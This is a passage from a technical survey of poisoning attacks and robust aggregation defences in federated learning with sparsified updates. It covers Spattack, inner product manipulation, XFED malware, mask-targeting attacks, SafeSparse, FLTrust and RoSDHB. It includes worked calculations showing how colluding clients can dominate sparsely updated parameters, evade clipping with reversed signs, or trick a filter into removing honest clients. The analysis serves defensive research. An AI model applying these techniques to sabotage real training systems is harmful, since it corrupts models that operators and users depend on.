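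Zhang, Zhang and colleagues held back one item per user and ranked it among 100 items the user had not interacted with. The hit rate is the percentage of users whose held-back item ranks in the top ten. Random ranking gives about 10%. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 41% on MovieLens 100K, 46% on MovieLens 1M and 69% on Steam.

The next table gives the hit rates under the attack with full knowledge and no limit on items, when 1% or 5% of clients are malicious.

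| Rule | MovieLens 100K, 1% | MovieLens 100K, 5% | MovieLens 1M, 1% | MovieLens 1M, 5% | Steam, 1% | Steam, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10 | 9 | 21 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Median | 35 | 7 | 44 | 9 | 23 | 6 |
| Trimmed mean | 35 | 7 | 42 | 9 | 25 | 6 |
| Krum | 31 | 9 | 36 | 9 | 21 | 6 |
| Length clipping | 32 | 10 | 45 | 21 | 13 | 13 |

When 5% of clients are malicious, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all do worse than random ranking. If every client sent a full update, attackers could push the median outside the range of honest values only by controlling about half of the clients. The failure at 5% is therefore strong evidence that the small number of clients sending updates for each item matters.

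When attackers make up 1% of clients, the same rules lose little on the two film data sets. This is consistent with the attackers being far fewer than the average number of interactions per item (9 against 59 on MovieLens 100K, and 61 against 270 on MovieLens 1M). On Steam, the 37 attackers exceed the average of 22 interactions per item, and the median's hit rate falls to less than half its value without an attack. When the attackers on MovieLens 1M increase to 186, or 3% of clients, the median's hit rate drops from 44% to 8%.

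Averaging and the median differ most with a single attacker on MovieLens 100K. Under plain averaging, the attacker lowers the hit rate from 41% to 10% if it can poison every item, and to 25% if it can poison only a limited number. Under the median, the hit rate stays at 38% in both cases, the same as without an attack. Five attackers lower it by less than 3% of its original value.

Attackers with a limit on items also achieve little against the median when they make up 1% of clients, lowering the hit rate by 4% to 9% of its original value on the three data sets. On Steam, the percentage of users whose held-back item reaches the top five rises by a fifth. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues write that the limited attack still significantly degrades recommendations at 1%, but their figures support this for the plain average and not for the median. With 5% of clients malicious, the limited attack lowers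 the median's hit rate by 46% on MovieLens 100K and by 81% or more on the other two data sets.

Random vectors can do as much harm as reversed gradients once the attackers outnumber the honest clients sending updates for a parameter. On MovieLens 1M, with 5% of clients malicious and no limit on items, random vectors reduce the hit rate under median aggregation to 9%. With clipping instead, the hit rate stays at 43%, because the random vectors are long and clipping shortens them. On Steam, the hit rate is only 4% even with clipping.

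Attacks can sometimes defeat plain averaging without exploiting sparsity. With plain averaging and 3% of clients malicious, A Little Is Enough and label flipping barely lower the hit rates on the film data sets, while Spattack with full knowledge lowers them by more than 60%. On Steam, however, an older attack that adds noise against the direction of the average honest gradient lowers the hit rate to 6%, compared with 13% for Spattack with full knowledge and 3% for Spattack with random vectors.

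### What carries over to top-k

In any system where the server aggregates each parameter over only the clients that sent it, a small group can control a parameter if its members all send it and outnumber the honest clients that do. For example, if four colluders and three honest clients send a neural-network parameter, the median of the seven values can be a malicious one.

However, attackers can reach far fewer parameters under top-k. Spattack's most damaging versions send gradients for every item, but a server that expects k entries can reject such a message. Five colluders training a ResNet-20 at a density of 1% can send 13,500 entries between them per round. That lets them control at most 5% of the parameters, and only if no honest client sends any of the same ones. If three honest clients send each targeted parameter, the attackers need four entries per parameter to outnumber them, so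 the limit falls to 3,375 parameters, or 1.25%. The attackers can choose new targets in the next round or keep pushing the same ones.

The versions of Spattack with a limit on items are therefore closer to an attack on top-k. They still do not show how well an attacker could do by choosing its mask carefully, because they sample items by popularity, which sends more gradients to the items that are hardest to dominate.

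Attackers also have a harder time predicting which parameters few honest clients will update. In a recommender system, a user's purchases change slowly, and an attacker can often see which items are popular. Top-k masks change from round to round, and error feedback eventually brings neglected entries into the mask. But a poisoned parameter can have wider effects in a neural network, where a single weight in an early layer can affect the output for every image, while an item's vector mainly affects that item's ranking.

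Under top-k, the server can also request gradients that clients left out, because a client has usually computed the gradient of any neural-network parameter it omits. The server cannot get more honest gradients for a game this way, because users who have never played it have no direct evidence about it.

### Attacks that optimise positions

Searches of the preprint literature found no attack that directly optimises top-k masks to control parameters, although one may exist elsewhere. Researchers usually test top-k systems with attacks that alter the values clients send. *The Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks in Federated Learning with Compression* (2025), for example, considers random noise, A Little Is Enough, Min-Max and inner product manipulation.

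The most similar attack targets federated ranking learning, in which clients send rankings instead of gradients. The network's weights are random and stay fixed. Each client ranks the connections in every layer by how useful they are on its own data, the server adds up the ranks, and the network keeps only the highest-scoring connections. A malicious client can influence the model only by changing its rankings. The attack in *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) exploits the fact that some connections lie close to the cut-off.

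Suppose a layer has 1,000 connections. A client can give a connection any rank from 1 to 1,000, so switching from one extreme to the other changes the connection's total by 999. Five malicious clients can change it by 4,995. They can push a connection below the cut-off if it starts 3,000 points above it, but not if it starts 6,000 points above, so any effort spent on the second connection is wasted.

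Gong and colleagues consider a server that picks 25 of 1,000 clients each round. They calculate that a single malicious client among the 25 could move 11% of the connections across the cut-off on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10 if it targeted them one at a time, but not necessarily all in the same round. Ten malicious clients could move any connection across the cut-off.

The attackers do not see the honest rankings, so they estimate the totals either by training on their own clean data or from the ranking the server published in the previous round. They then search for rankings of the vulnerable connections that change the totals as much as possible. Since a ranking is discrete, they optimise a continuous approximation and convert the result back into a ranking.

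When 20% of clients were malicious, the attack lowered accuracy by an average of 53% of its original value across data sets, networks and defences, which was 3.7 times as much as the other attacks tested. The main experiments spread the data evenly among clients. By contrast, in Gong and colleagues' small worked example, an attacker that reverses its entire ranking does not change which connections the network keeps.

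This is good evidence that choosing positions can matter even when attackers cannot choose any values. The attackers gain by concentrating on close decisions. Every client ranks every connection, so the attackers' share of the votes stays at 20% throughout, and the result does not confirm the effect of a high contributor share.

The hybrid attack of Özfatura and colleagues addresses the choice of sensitive weights, but when clients send full updates, the attackers supply the same share of the values for every weight.

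An attack on top-k masks could rank each parameter by multiplying the attackers' expected share of the clients that send it by the parameter's effect on the loss. Suppose one parameter has a gradient of 0.5 and 60 honest senders, and another has a gradient of 0.05 and one honest sender. Five colluding clients would make up 5/65, or 7.7%, of the senders for the first parameter and 5/6, or 83%, for the second. For a small malicious deviation of the same size, the loss would rise in proportion to 0.077 × 0.5 = 0.038 for the first and 0.83 × 0.05 = 0.042 for the second. The second parameter would therefore be a slightly better target despite its much smaller gradient.

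The attackers could estimate both factors without seeing any honest client's message. They could use their own data to compute approximate gradients and likely top-k masks. If the server broadcasts the full model each round and applies no momentum of its own, then probably no client sent a value for a parameter that did not change.

The attackers' advantage at a neglected parameter may not last. Honest clients often leave out a parameter because it is near its best value and its gradient is small. Once the attackers move it away from that value, the gradient grows, more honest clients send it, and the attackers' share of the updates falls. This correction is weaker for a backdoor in a rarely updated parameter, because the backdoor may barely change the loss on honest clients' data. For an untargeted attack, the lasting damage depends on whether the attackers can find new targets faster than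 honest clients repair the old ones. Only an experiment with adaptive masks could measure this.

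## Can the server catch reversed signs and odd masks that distance misses?

Attackers who have chosen their positions still have to choose values. One simple choice is to compute an honest update and reverse every sign, which makes the update harmful without changing its length. If a is an honest client's update and another client sends −b instead of b, the squared distance between the two changes by

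‖a + b‖² − ‖a − b‖² = 4⟨a, b⟩.

For two full updates of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95, reversing one raises the squared distance between them from 0.1 to 3.9. With disjoint masks, the inner product is zero, so the squared distance is 2 whether or not one is reversed.

Real masks overlap a little. The overlap early in ResNet-18 training suggested an inner product of roughly 0.04 to 0.16 between sparsified updates of length 1. At 0.04, reversing an update's signs raises its squared distance from another update from 1.92 to 2.08, and an honest update 8% longer than the others is just as far away. At 0.16, the squared distance rises from 1.68 to 2.32, and an honest update would have to be 32% longer to be that far away.

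### Attacks on the direction of descent

Gradient descent lowers the loss only if the server's step has a positive inner product with the true gradient. The guarantees for robust rules instead limit the distance between the rule's result and the honest mean. If that limit is loose enough, the step can point in exactly the wrong direction, as in the earlier example of a reversed and doubled mean.

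*Fall of Empires* introduced inner product manipulation to exploit this gap. It also proposed a stricter definition of robustness, under which the expected result of a rule F must satisfy

⟨g, E[F(g₁, …, gₙ)]⟩ ≥ 0,

where g is the expected honest gradient. In the attack, every malicious client sends −ε times the mean of the honest updates. The factor ε sets the size of the malicious update, and at ε = 1 it is exactly as long as the honest mean.

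The coordinate-wise median is weak against a large ε. If three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for one parameter and two malicious ones send −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, although the honest mean is +0.1. When honest clients outnumber malicious ones by one, the attackers can always make the median equal the lowest honest value. The paper proves that this value is negative on average if the true gradient entry is positive but smaller than σ/√(h − 1), where σ is the standard deviation of the honest values and h is the number of honest clients. With 13 honest clients out of 25, this threshold is 0.29σ.

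Krum is weak against a small ε because identical malicious updates are at distance zero from one another, which lowers their scores. Suppose six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three malicious ones all send −0.1. Each malicious client scores 0.0244 and the best honest client scores 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1, although the honest mean is about +0.22.

The experiments trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, whose data all came from the same distribution. Twelve clients were malicious in the median tests and 11 in the Krum tests. The median failed for every positive ε tested, and training stalled even when the attackers sent only zeros. Krum failed for small ε and even at ε = 1, but it rejected much larger updates.

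These results also explain why earlier tests looked reassuring. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against a very long reversed vector, the version that Krum rejects most easily. An earlier test of the median used flipped labels, which probably produced values on both sides of the honest ones. However, the attackers in *Fall of Empires* saw all honest gradients and made up nearly half of the clients, so the experiments show the worst case but don't measure how common it is.

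### Why clipping misses a reversal

A reversed update has the same length as the original, so it passes a length limit whenever the original would.

With full updates and plain averaging, this kind of reversal slows training but does not reverse its direction. If twelve honest clients send m and eight malicious ones send −m, the average is (12m − 8m)/20 = 0.2m, which still points in the direction of m. To reverse it, the attackers would need an ε above 1.5, and clipping makes that harder.

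When clients' masks differ, however, a small minority of attackers can outnumber the honest clients at the parameters they target. The attackers can then reverse the direction of the combined update at those parameters using values of normal size, so clipping doesn't stop them.

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, plain averaging collapsed under inner product manipulation when eight of twenty clients were malicious. If every client had contributed equally to every block, reversing updates at their normal size would have slowed training but not made it collapse. The collapse therefore suggests that the malicious values were larger than normal, that malicious clients outnumbered honest ones in some blocks, or that the attack reversed the model parameters instead of the changes to them. The result does not isolate the effect of a reversal at normal size.

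### Counting signs and comparing them

Some defences ignore the size of the entries and use only their signs. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes one called SignGuard. The server calculates the fractions of positive, negative and zero entries in each update, groups clients with similar fractions, and averages the updates in the largest group.

The server can compare the fraction of positive entries in sparse updates even when clients have no positions in common. For ResNet-20 at a density of 1%, each client sends 2,700 entries, so this fraction varies by chance by only about one percentage point. If 55% of the entries that honest clients send are positive, a reversed update is easy to detect because only 45% of its entries are. But if honest updates are half positive and half negative, reversing one leaves the fraction unchanged, and counting can't detect it. An attacker that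 can choose its positions can also produce any fraction it likes.

Comparing signs position by position avoids this problem but only works at positions that both clients sent. Over those positions, the cosine similarity of the signs equals the share that agree minus the share that disagree. If two honest clients agree on 60% of signs, their expected similarity is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which becomes −0.2 if one of them reverses its update.

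At a density of 1%, two random masks for ResNet-20 share only about 27 positions, so the standard error of the sign cosine is about 0.19, as large as the signal. By chance, about one in seven honest pairs would have a negative sign cosine, and about one in seven pairs with a single reversed update would have a positive one. The next table shows how quickly this improves as density increases, assuming random masks and independent signs.

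| Density | Shared positions | Standard error of the sign cosine | Expected cosine of 0.2, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27 | 0.19 | 1.1 |
| 2% | 108 | 0.094 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 675 | 0.038 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 2,700 | 0.019 | 11 |
| 50% | 67,500 | 0.004 | 53 |

Top-k masks that overlap more than random ones would provide more shared positions. But neighbouring parameters often change together, so 27 shared positions may carry less information than 27 independent ones.

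The server could also add up comparisons over many rounds. After 100 rounds at a density of 1%, two clients with changing masks would have shared about 2,700 positions, as many as in one round at 10%. This works if the same few clients take part in every round, as hospitals or banks might, but not for phones. Mouri and colleagues simulate a system with 50,000 clients in which the server picks 500 per round, so two given clients would both be picked in about one round out of 10,000.

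Sign comparison is much better at finding copies. If two colluders send identical signs, they agree at all 27 shared positions. Two honest clients that agree on 60% of signs would match at all 27 in about one in a million pairs. This favours searching for suspiciously similar clients rather than reversed ones.

### How SafeSparse filters clients

The defence of Jin and colleagues, which early versions of their paper call FLARE and later ones SafeSparse, combines a check of the masks with a search for similar signs. In each round, the server takes these steps:

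1. It computes the Jaccard similarity of every pair of masks. A client's Jaccard score is its average similarity to all the other clients.
2. It takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores, multiplies it by a factor β (0.6 by default) and removes every client whose score is below the result.
3. For each remaining client, it subtracts the previous shared model from the parameters received and keeps only the signs of the differences. It skips parameters that no client sent in the previous round, because it has no earlier value for them.
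4. For each pair of clients, it computes the sign cosine over the positions that both sent. One minus this value serves as the distance between the two.
5. It runs DBSCAN, a standard clustering method that finds dense groups. A client can start a group if enough clients, itself included, lie within a certain radius. The required number is γ times the number of clients, which is 4 out of 20 at the default γ of 0.2. The radius is the average distance from a client to its fourth nearest neighbour.
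6. It removes every client that belongs to a group and averages the rest, block by block.

In its last step, SafeSparse treats close neighbours as evidence of collusion, whereas Krum trusts updates that have them. Jin and colleagues base this step on an experiment with unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data and their four attacks. The signs in the eight malicious clients' updates agreed with one another much more than those in the twelve honest clients' updates did.

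Suppose 12 honest clients have a sign cosine of 0.2 with one another, so their distance is 0.8. Eight attackers all send the same reversed update, so they are at distance 0 from one another and 1.2 from the honest clients. If each client counts as its own first neighbour, the distance to the fourth neighbour is 0 for the attackers and 0.8 for the honest clients. The grouping radius is the average of this distance over all 20 clients, 12 × 0.8/20 = 0.48. The attackers are within this radius of one another and form a group, while no honest client is that close to any other client. The server removes the attackers and keeps the honest clients.

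### What the tests show

Jin and colleagues tested their defence in the same experiments as the standard rules. Eight of the twenty clients were malicious, and the default density was 50%. They trained a ResNet-20 on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with evenly distributed data and with moderately uneven data. In every round, every client made one pass over its data. The attacks began in round 10.

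Under all four attacks, the defence kept accuracy high and stable on all three data sets. The later version of the paper reports that the defence recovers up to 25.7% accuracy. FedSign, an older defence that also compares signs, was only partly effective and performed poorly on CIFAR-100. Lowering the share of malicious clients from 40% to 30% or 20% made little difference to the new defence.

This is good evidence that the filter works against eight coordinated attackers when clients send half of their parameters, but weak evidence that it works at the densities where sparsification saves the most communication. Two random masks for ResNet-20 share about 43,000 positions at 40% density, the lowest tested, compared with 27 at 1%. Jin and colleagues note that lower densities may make detection unstable. If detection is already unstable at 40%, a shortage of shared positions is unlikely to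 be the cause, and the shortage at 1% would be an additional problem.

The later version of the paper adds a convergence proof, but the proof assumes that the filter works, so it gives no further reason to expect that it will.

### How much the mask check contributes

None of the four attacks optimises the mask, so the tests give the mask check little to do. The factor β determines how unusual a mask must be before the server removes the client. Rearranging the threshold shows that the client with the lowest Jaccard score fails only if

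lowest score < β/(2 − β) × highest score.

Jin and colleagues tried five values of β on CIFAR-100.

| β | Server removes the lowest client if its score is below this share of the highest | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | defence works |
| 0.4 | 25% | defence works |
| 0.6 | 43% | defence works (default) |
| 0.8 | 67% | defence works, but the server also removes honest clients |
| 1.0 | 100% | defence works, but the server also removes honest clients |

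At a density of 50%, a client with a random mask scores about one third, and no score can exceed 1. A β of 0.2 therefore cannot exclude even a random mask. The defence still worked at that setting, so most of its success in these tests must come from the search for similar signs.

The default β of 0.6 is not much stricter. Suppose all twelve honest clients send identical masks and eight attackers send random ones. The honest clients score 0.72, because the attackers' masks lower their averages, and the attackers score 0.33. The threshold is 0.6 × (0.72 + 0.33)/2, or about 0.32, so every attacker passes.

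Coordinated masks can also pass. If the honest clients all send one half of the model and the eight attackers all send the other half, the two sets of masks do not overlap. Each attacker still scores 7/19, or 0.37, because its mask perfectly matches those of the seven other attackers. The honest clients score 11/19, or 0.58, which puts the threshold at 0.28. The mask check is meant to exclude isolated groups like this, but it cannot detect a large one because it averages over all clients.

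In this example, the attackers are the only clients that send their half of the model. If no client sent those parameters in the previous round, the sign check skips them too. From the next round on, the server would have earlier values for them and could notice that the attackers' signs match. An attacker could respond by switching to other parameters that nobody had just sent, although honest clients' masks would leave fewer of these in practice.

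These examples are calculations from the published formulas, not experiments. They show that the index poisoning described by Jin and colleagues could get past their mask check at its default setting. It is not known how much damage the poisoning would do before the sign check caught it.

### When the filter removes the honest clients

The parameter γ sets the smallest group that the server can detect. Jin and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05, and the defence failed once γ exceeded 0.4. With 20 clients, γ = 0.4 requires a group of eight, which is the number of attackers, while the next value tested, 0.45, requires nine.

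Distance-based defences have another problem besides missing the attackers. In the worked example, the distance is 0 between attackers, 0.8 between honest clients and 1.2 between an attacker and an honest client. These distances give the following results.

| Attackers out of 20 | γ | Smallest group | Radius | Clients the server removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.48 | 8 attackers |
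| 8 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.48 | 8 attackers |
| 8 | 0.45 | 9 | 0.96 | 12 honest clients |
| 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.64 | 4 attackers |
| 3 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.86 | 17 honest clients |

When γ is 0.45, an attacker's ninth nearest neighbour is an honest client 1.2 away. This widens the radius to 0.96, so the twelve honest clients, which are 0.8 apart, now form a group. The attackers are too few to form one. The server removes every honest client and averages the malicious updates.

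The same thing happens at the default γ if there are only three attackers. The smallest group of attackers in the tests had four (20% of 20 clients), which is also the smallest that the default setting can detect. Removing one attacker could therefore make the attack more successful. Real distances between honest clients vary, so the server would probably keep some of those clients, but it would still start with the ones that agree most.

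A server that follows the published steps removes honest clients even when nobody attacks. In every round, at least one client's distance to its fourth neighbour is no larger than the average. That client and its neighbours form a group, so the server removes at least four clients. Training still went well before the attacks began, so either enough honest clients remained or the software has a safeguard that the published steps omit.

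Honest clients with similar data are most at risk of being mistaken for attackers. Four hospitals that treat the same rare disease might send updates with much the same signs, and the server would treat them as colluders. Removing them would deprive the model of information missing from the other clients' data.

Attackers can also avoid looking too similar to one another if each computes an update on its own data and reverses it before sending. Reversing two updates doesn't change the positions where they agree, so attackers with ordinary data resemble one another as much as honest clients do. In the example, honest clients and attackers would form two groups with the same distances inside each, and the published steps give no basis for choosing between them. A server that kept the larger group could tell them apart at a density of 50%. At 1%, noise in the sign cosines would make the groups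 harder to separate.

### Attackers who never communicate

Most attacks on robust rules are designed for attackers who coordinate. Mouri and colleagues argue that this is impractical at scale. In a system with a million phones, an attacker who needs 20% of the clients would have to control 200,000 devices and keep them in contact, which firewalls might detect. They propose malware that works on each device separately. It uses only the device's own data and the shared models that the server broadcasts, and it has no information about which defence the server uses.

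Their attack, XFED, starts from w, the model that the device obtains by honest training. In its stronger version, the device sends

w − μ × w/‖w‖.

The factor μ limits how far the malicious model lies from the honest one. The device calculates it from past changes in the shared model. For each parameter, it adds the median of those changes to λ times their median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme rounds cannot distort. The length of the resulting vector is μ. With λ = 4, the value used in the experiments, μ is about 2.7 times the typical length of one change in the shared model if past changes follow a normal distribution around zero. Averaging cancels noise, so a single client's honest change is often longer than the change in the shared model, and a shift of this size can pass as normal variation.

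The next table gives percentage accuracy without an attack and under XFED, calculated from the losses that Mouri and colleagues report. The MNIST tests use 100 clients and the CIFAR-10 tests use 50. A fifth of the clients are malicious, and all clients send full updates. Clipped clustering limits the length of each update, splits the clients into two groups and averages the updates from the larger group. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are unusually similar over many rounds. FLTrust uses a small data set held by the server.

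| Defence | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, XFED | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95 | 14 | 87 | 10 |
| Median | 95 | 82 | 82 | 56 |
| Multi-Krum | 95 | 82 | 82 | 60 |
| Clipped clustering | 94 | 14 | 81 | 18 |
| SignGuard | 95 | 14 | 84 | 55 |
| FoolsGold | 95 | 59 | 85 | 32 |
| FLTrust | 95 | 88 | 80 | 71 |

SignGuard and clipped clustering do no better than plain averaging on MNIST, while the median and multi-Krum lose only about 12 points. Sign-based defences are therefore not always better than distance-based ones. Mouri and colleagues report that XFED defeats SignGuard, clipped clustering, FoolsGold and two other defences on MNIST, even with only 5% of clients malicious.

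The formula suggests that this happens because XFED shrinks the model towards zero. The malicious model is shorter than the honest one, so clipping the length of the uploaded model has no effect. As long as μ is smaller than the length of w, every parameter also keeps its sign, so counting signs in the uploaded model does not expose the attack. Counting signs in the changes may work better, but only if the balance of positive and negative entries differs between malicious and honest changes.

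Although the devices never communicate, their malicious updates are not independent. Every device starts from the same shared model, so w points in nearly the same direction for all of them, and they all pull the model the same way. SafeSparse's sign check might detect this. Suppose honest changes are unrelated to one another and the entries are normally distributed. Two malicious changes then have a sign cosine of about 0.33 if μ equals the length of one honest change, and about 0.68 if μ is 2.7 times that length. Honest pairs in the earlier example had 0.2, so XFED could stand out.

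Group size is a larger obstacle. At the default γ, SafeSparse can detect a group only if it contains at least a fifth of all clients, or 20 out of 100, so five attackers could send identical updates and still escape. An operator could lower γ to 0.05 to detect groups of five, but would then be more likely to remove small groups of honest clients with similar data by mistake. Neither paper tests XFED against SafeSparse or on sparsified updates, so this is an inference from their formulas.

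### Comparing clients with a reference

FLTrust compares each client's update with the server's own gradient, not with other clients' updates. The server computes this gradient each round from a small set of clean examples and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction. FLTrust was the most reliable defence in tests by Mouri and colleagues, who gave the server 100 clean examples.

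The method may have an advantage for sparse updates that those tests do not measure. The server's gradient has a value for every parameter, so the server can use every position that a client sends. At a density of 1%, each comparison would cover 2,700 positions of ResNet-20 instead of 27, and the standard error of the sign cosine would fall from about 0.19 to 0.02. The server could then easily recognise a reversed update even if no two clients shared a position, as long as its gradient was a good guide to the honest updates.

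That condition is hard to guarantee. When Mouri and colleagues made the server's examples much less balanced across classes, accuracy under FLTrust on a 100-class data set of customer purchases fell from 74% to 62%. Unusual but useful data may also make an honest client's update differ from the server's gradient. Mouri and colleagues add that storing client data on the server breaks a basic principle of federated learning. An operator could use public data instead, but only if it resembles the clients' data.

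### The conflict with secure aggregation

All of these checks require the server to see each client's update. Many federated systems try to prevent this, because an update can reveal information about the client's data. In secure aggregation, clients hide their updates with random numbers that cancel in the sum, so the server learns only the sum. For example, if one client adds 37 to an entry and another subtracts 37 from the same entry, neither message reveals the true value, but the total is correct.

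When the server receives only the sum of the clients' updates, it cannot compute a Jaccard score, a sign cosine or the distances that Krum needs. If attackers reverse their signs, the server receives a smaller sum and cannot identify which clients caused it. Every defence that filters individual clients has this problem, with or without sparsification.

Sparsification adds a second leak, because the mask can reveal private information even if the values stay hidden. In a recommender system, for example, the mask may show which games a user has played. SafeSparse requires clients to send their masks openly, and Jin and colleagues exclude privacy attacks from their threat model. An operator that wants protection against both poisoning and privacy attacks would have to run the comparisons on encrypted messages, which requires extra computation and communication and so reduces the savings from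 sparsification.

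## Can compression be redesigned so that robust rules work again, and at what cost?

Separate masks weaken robust rules when the server compares the sparse messages directly. The server can avoid this by setting one mask for all clients. It can also store a full vector for each client, update that vector with every sparse message and compare the stored vectors. Alternatively, every client can send one bit for each parameter, without a mask.

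### A mask set by the server

Gupta and colleagues use a shared mask in RoSDHB, short for Robust Sparsified Distributed Heavy-Ball ("heavy-ball" is an old name for momentum). Each round has five steps:

1. The server draws k of the d positions at random and sends this mask to all clients along with the current model.
2. Each honest client computes its gradient on all of its data and returns the k values at those positions, in order and without indices.
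3. The server puts the values in their places, multiplies them by d/k and fills the other positions with zeros.
4. The server keeps a momentum for each client. It multiplies the old momentum by β and adds 1 − β times the new reconstruction.
5. The server applies a robust rule, such as the trimmed mean, to the n momenta and uses the result to change the model.

The mask costs almost nothing to send, because the server and clients can generate it from a common random seed.

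A malicious client can still send any k values, but the server's mask determines which parameters they belong to. This rules out index poisoning. If five of 100 clients are malicious, they make up 5% of the contributors to every parameter in the mask. The coordinate-wise rules also get a value from every client for each of these parameters, so they no longer return zero just because most clients sent nothing.

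The next table shows how the shared mask and the momentum affect distances at a density of 1%. It gives the expected squared distance between two honest updates of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95, and between the same two updates after one client reverses the signs of its update. The calculation assumes each client's gradient stays the same from round to round.

| Momentum | Shared mask, both honest | Shared mask, one reversed | Separate masks, both honest | Separate masks, one reversed |
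|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 390 | 198.1 | 201.9 |
| β = 0.9 | 0.6 | 24 | 10.5 | 14.3 |
| β = 0.99 | 0.15 | 5.8 | 1.1 | 4.9 |

With a shared mask, a reversal makes the squared distance 39 times as large, with or without momentum. Momentum is still useful because it reduces the random error that the mask adds to each step of the model. With separate masks, the server needs strong momentum to detect the reversal at all. The drawback is that strong momentum relies on outdated gradients. At β = 0.99 it averages over roughly the last hundred rounds, which includes gradients computed on earlier versions of the model.

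### What the proof for RoSDHB covers

Gupta and colleagues assume that the mean squared distance of the honest gradients from their average is at most G² + B² times the squared length of that average. After T rounds, the expected squared length of the honest average gradient at the returned model is then at most of the order of

(d/k)/(T(1 − κB²)) + κG²/(1 − κB²).

The first term shrinks as training continues, and the second is the error that remains. The density k/d appears only in the first term, so compression slows training but does not raise the final error.

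The first term is d/k divided by 1 − κB², so attackers affect it only if B is positive, and compression then multiplies their effect. The theorem requires κB² to be at most 1/7, so attackers can increase this term by at most a sixth. If the bound is 1,000 rounds with full updates and no attackers, attackers could add up to about 167 rounds at full density and up to about 16,700 at a density of 1%.

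Under the same bound, compression may not save bandwidth. At a density of 1%, training could take 100 times as many rounds as with full updates. If it did, each client would upload as many values in total as without compression, and the server would make 100 times as many broadcasts of the full model.

The proof also requires impractical settings. The learning rate must be at most k/(23,200 dL), where L limits how fast the gradient changes as the model moves. At a density of 1% and the largest learning rate allowed, the prescribed momentum averages over about 190,000 rounds, whereas the experiments ran for 250 or 300. The practical case for RoSDHB therefore depends on the experiments.

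### How RoSDHB performed

Gupta and colleagues compared RoSDHB with Byz-DASHA-PAGE, an earlier algorithm in which each client draws its own random mask. They used ten honest clients with moderately uneven data and added one to nine attackers on MNIST and one to five on CIFAR-10. The server used the trimmed mean, and the attackers used inner product manipulation or A Little Is Enough.

With one or three attackers using inner product manipulation, RoSDHB reached over 92.5% accuracy on MNIST at densities of 10% and below, compared with about 88.5% for Byz-DASHA-PAGE. On CIFAR-10 it reached over 70%, compared with about 44%. The gap on MNIST was larger when the clients' data differed strongly. At a density of 10%, RoSDHB then reached 93.7% and Byz-DASHA-PAGE 71.9%. RoSDHB also needed less than a quarter as many rounds as Byz-DASHA-PAGE to reach the same accuracy on MNIST at a density of 10%,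 and less than half as many on CIFAR-10 at a density of 50%.

Lower densities made RoSDHB more vulnerable. It needed more rounds as the density fell, and adding attackers increased the number of rounds more at low densities than at high ones. The smaller messages fully made up for the extra rounds in some settings, but in others the total number of values sent did not fall steadily with density.

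These results support RoSDHB as a whole, but they do not isolate the effect of the shared mask, because the two algorithms also use momentum differently. On CIFAR-10, Byz-DASHA-PAGE needed fewer rounds at lower densities than at higher ones. If separate masks were the main cause of its poor accuracy there, it should have needed more. The lowest densities tested were 5% on MNIST, with a network of about 12,000 parameters, and 25% on CIFAR-10.

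With a shared random mask, each client also no longer sends its largest entries, which is the main advantage of top-k. The server could instead choose positions where the stored momenta are large, and Gupta and colleagues mention adaptive masks as future work. Attackers might then be able to influence the mask through the values they send.

### Full vectors rebuilt from compressed changes

Clients can keep their own masks if the server compares stored estimates, as in Byz-DM21, and each client sends only the largest differences between its update and its estimate. Take the two honest clients from the earlier four-parameter example, with updates

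A = (0.6, −0.5, 0.6, −0.5)

B = (0.5, −0.6, 0.5, −0.6).

Suppose both estimates start from zero and k = 2. After the first round, the squared distance between the estimates is 1.44, the same as between the sparse messages. If the updates stay the same, each client sends its other two entries in the second round. The estimates then equal the full updates, so the squared distance falls to its true value of 0.04. If a malicious client sent B with every sign reversed, the squared distance between its estimate and A's would be 4.84 after two rounds.

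At a density of 1%, a client would need 100 rounds to transfer an unchanging update this way. The published algorithms avoid this wait by having each client send one full vector before the first round. After that, the estimates only have to track changes, but they lag when the model changes quickly. If an entry drifts by 0.001 per round and the client sends it every hundredth round, the estimate is off by about 0.05 on average.

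Malicious clients can still choose which positions to send, but they gain much less from it. The server has an estimate from every client for every parameter, so the attackers' share is f/n everywhere. However, sparse messages no longer limit how many parameters an attacker can affect, because the estimate the server stores for that attacker can differ from the honest ones in every entry.

The server also has to compare the vectors in a useful way. *Communication-Efficient and Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Error Feedback* (Ghosh, Maity and colleagues, 2019) combines compressed gradients and error feedback with a filter based on gradient length. A reversed gradient would pass such a filter because reversing it doesn't change its length.

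### From Byz-VR-MARINA to Byz-DM21

Most work on this idea concerns a family of algorithms whose names begin with "Byz". *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning* (Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues, 2023) describes the starting point, Byz-VR-MARINA (Gorbunov and colleagues, 2023). In most rounds, each client computes gradients at the new and previous models on the same small batch of examples and sends a compressed version of the difference. In the remaining rounds, which occur with probability p, all clients compute the gradient on all their data and send it uncompressed, which clears the accumulated errors.

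The recommended p is at most about k/d. If p and the density k/d are both 1%, one round in a hundred is uncompressed on average, and it carries about as many values as the other 99 combined.

In Byz-VR-MARINA, clients add the difference to the server's aggregate from the previous round, which the attackers have already influenced. This makes the proven final error 1/p times larger than necessary, or 100 times in this example. Rammal and colleagues removed this factor by adding the difference to each client's own previous estimate. When honest gradients differ more from each other as they grow, the change also raises the proportion of attackers for which the proof holds by a factor of about 1/p.

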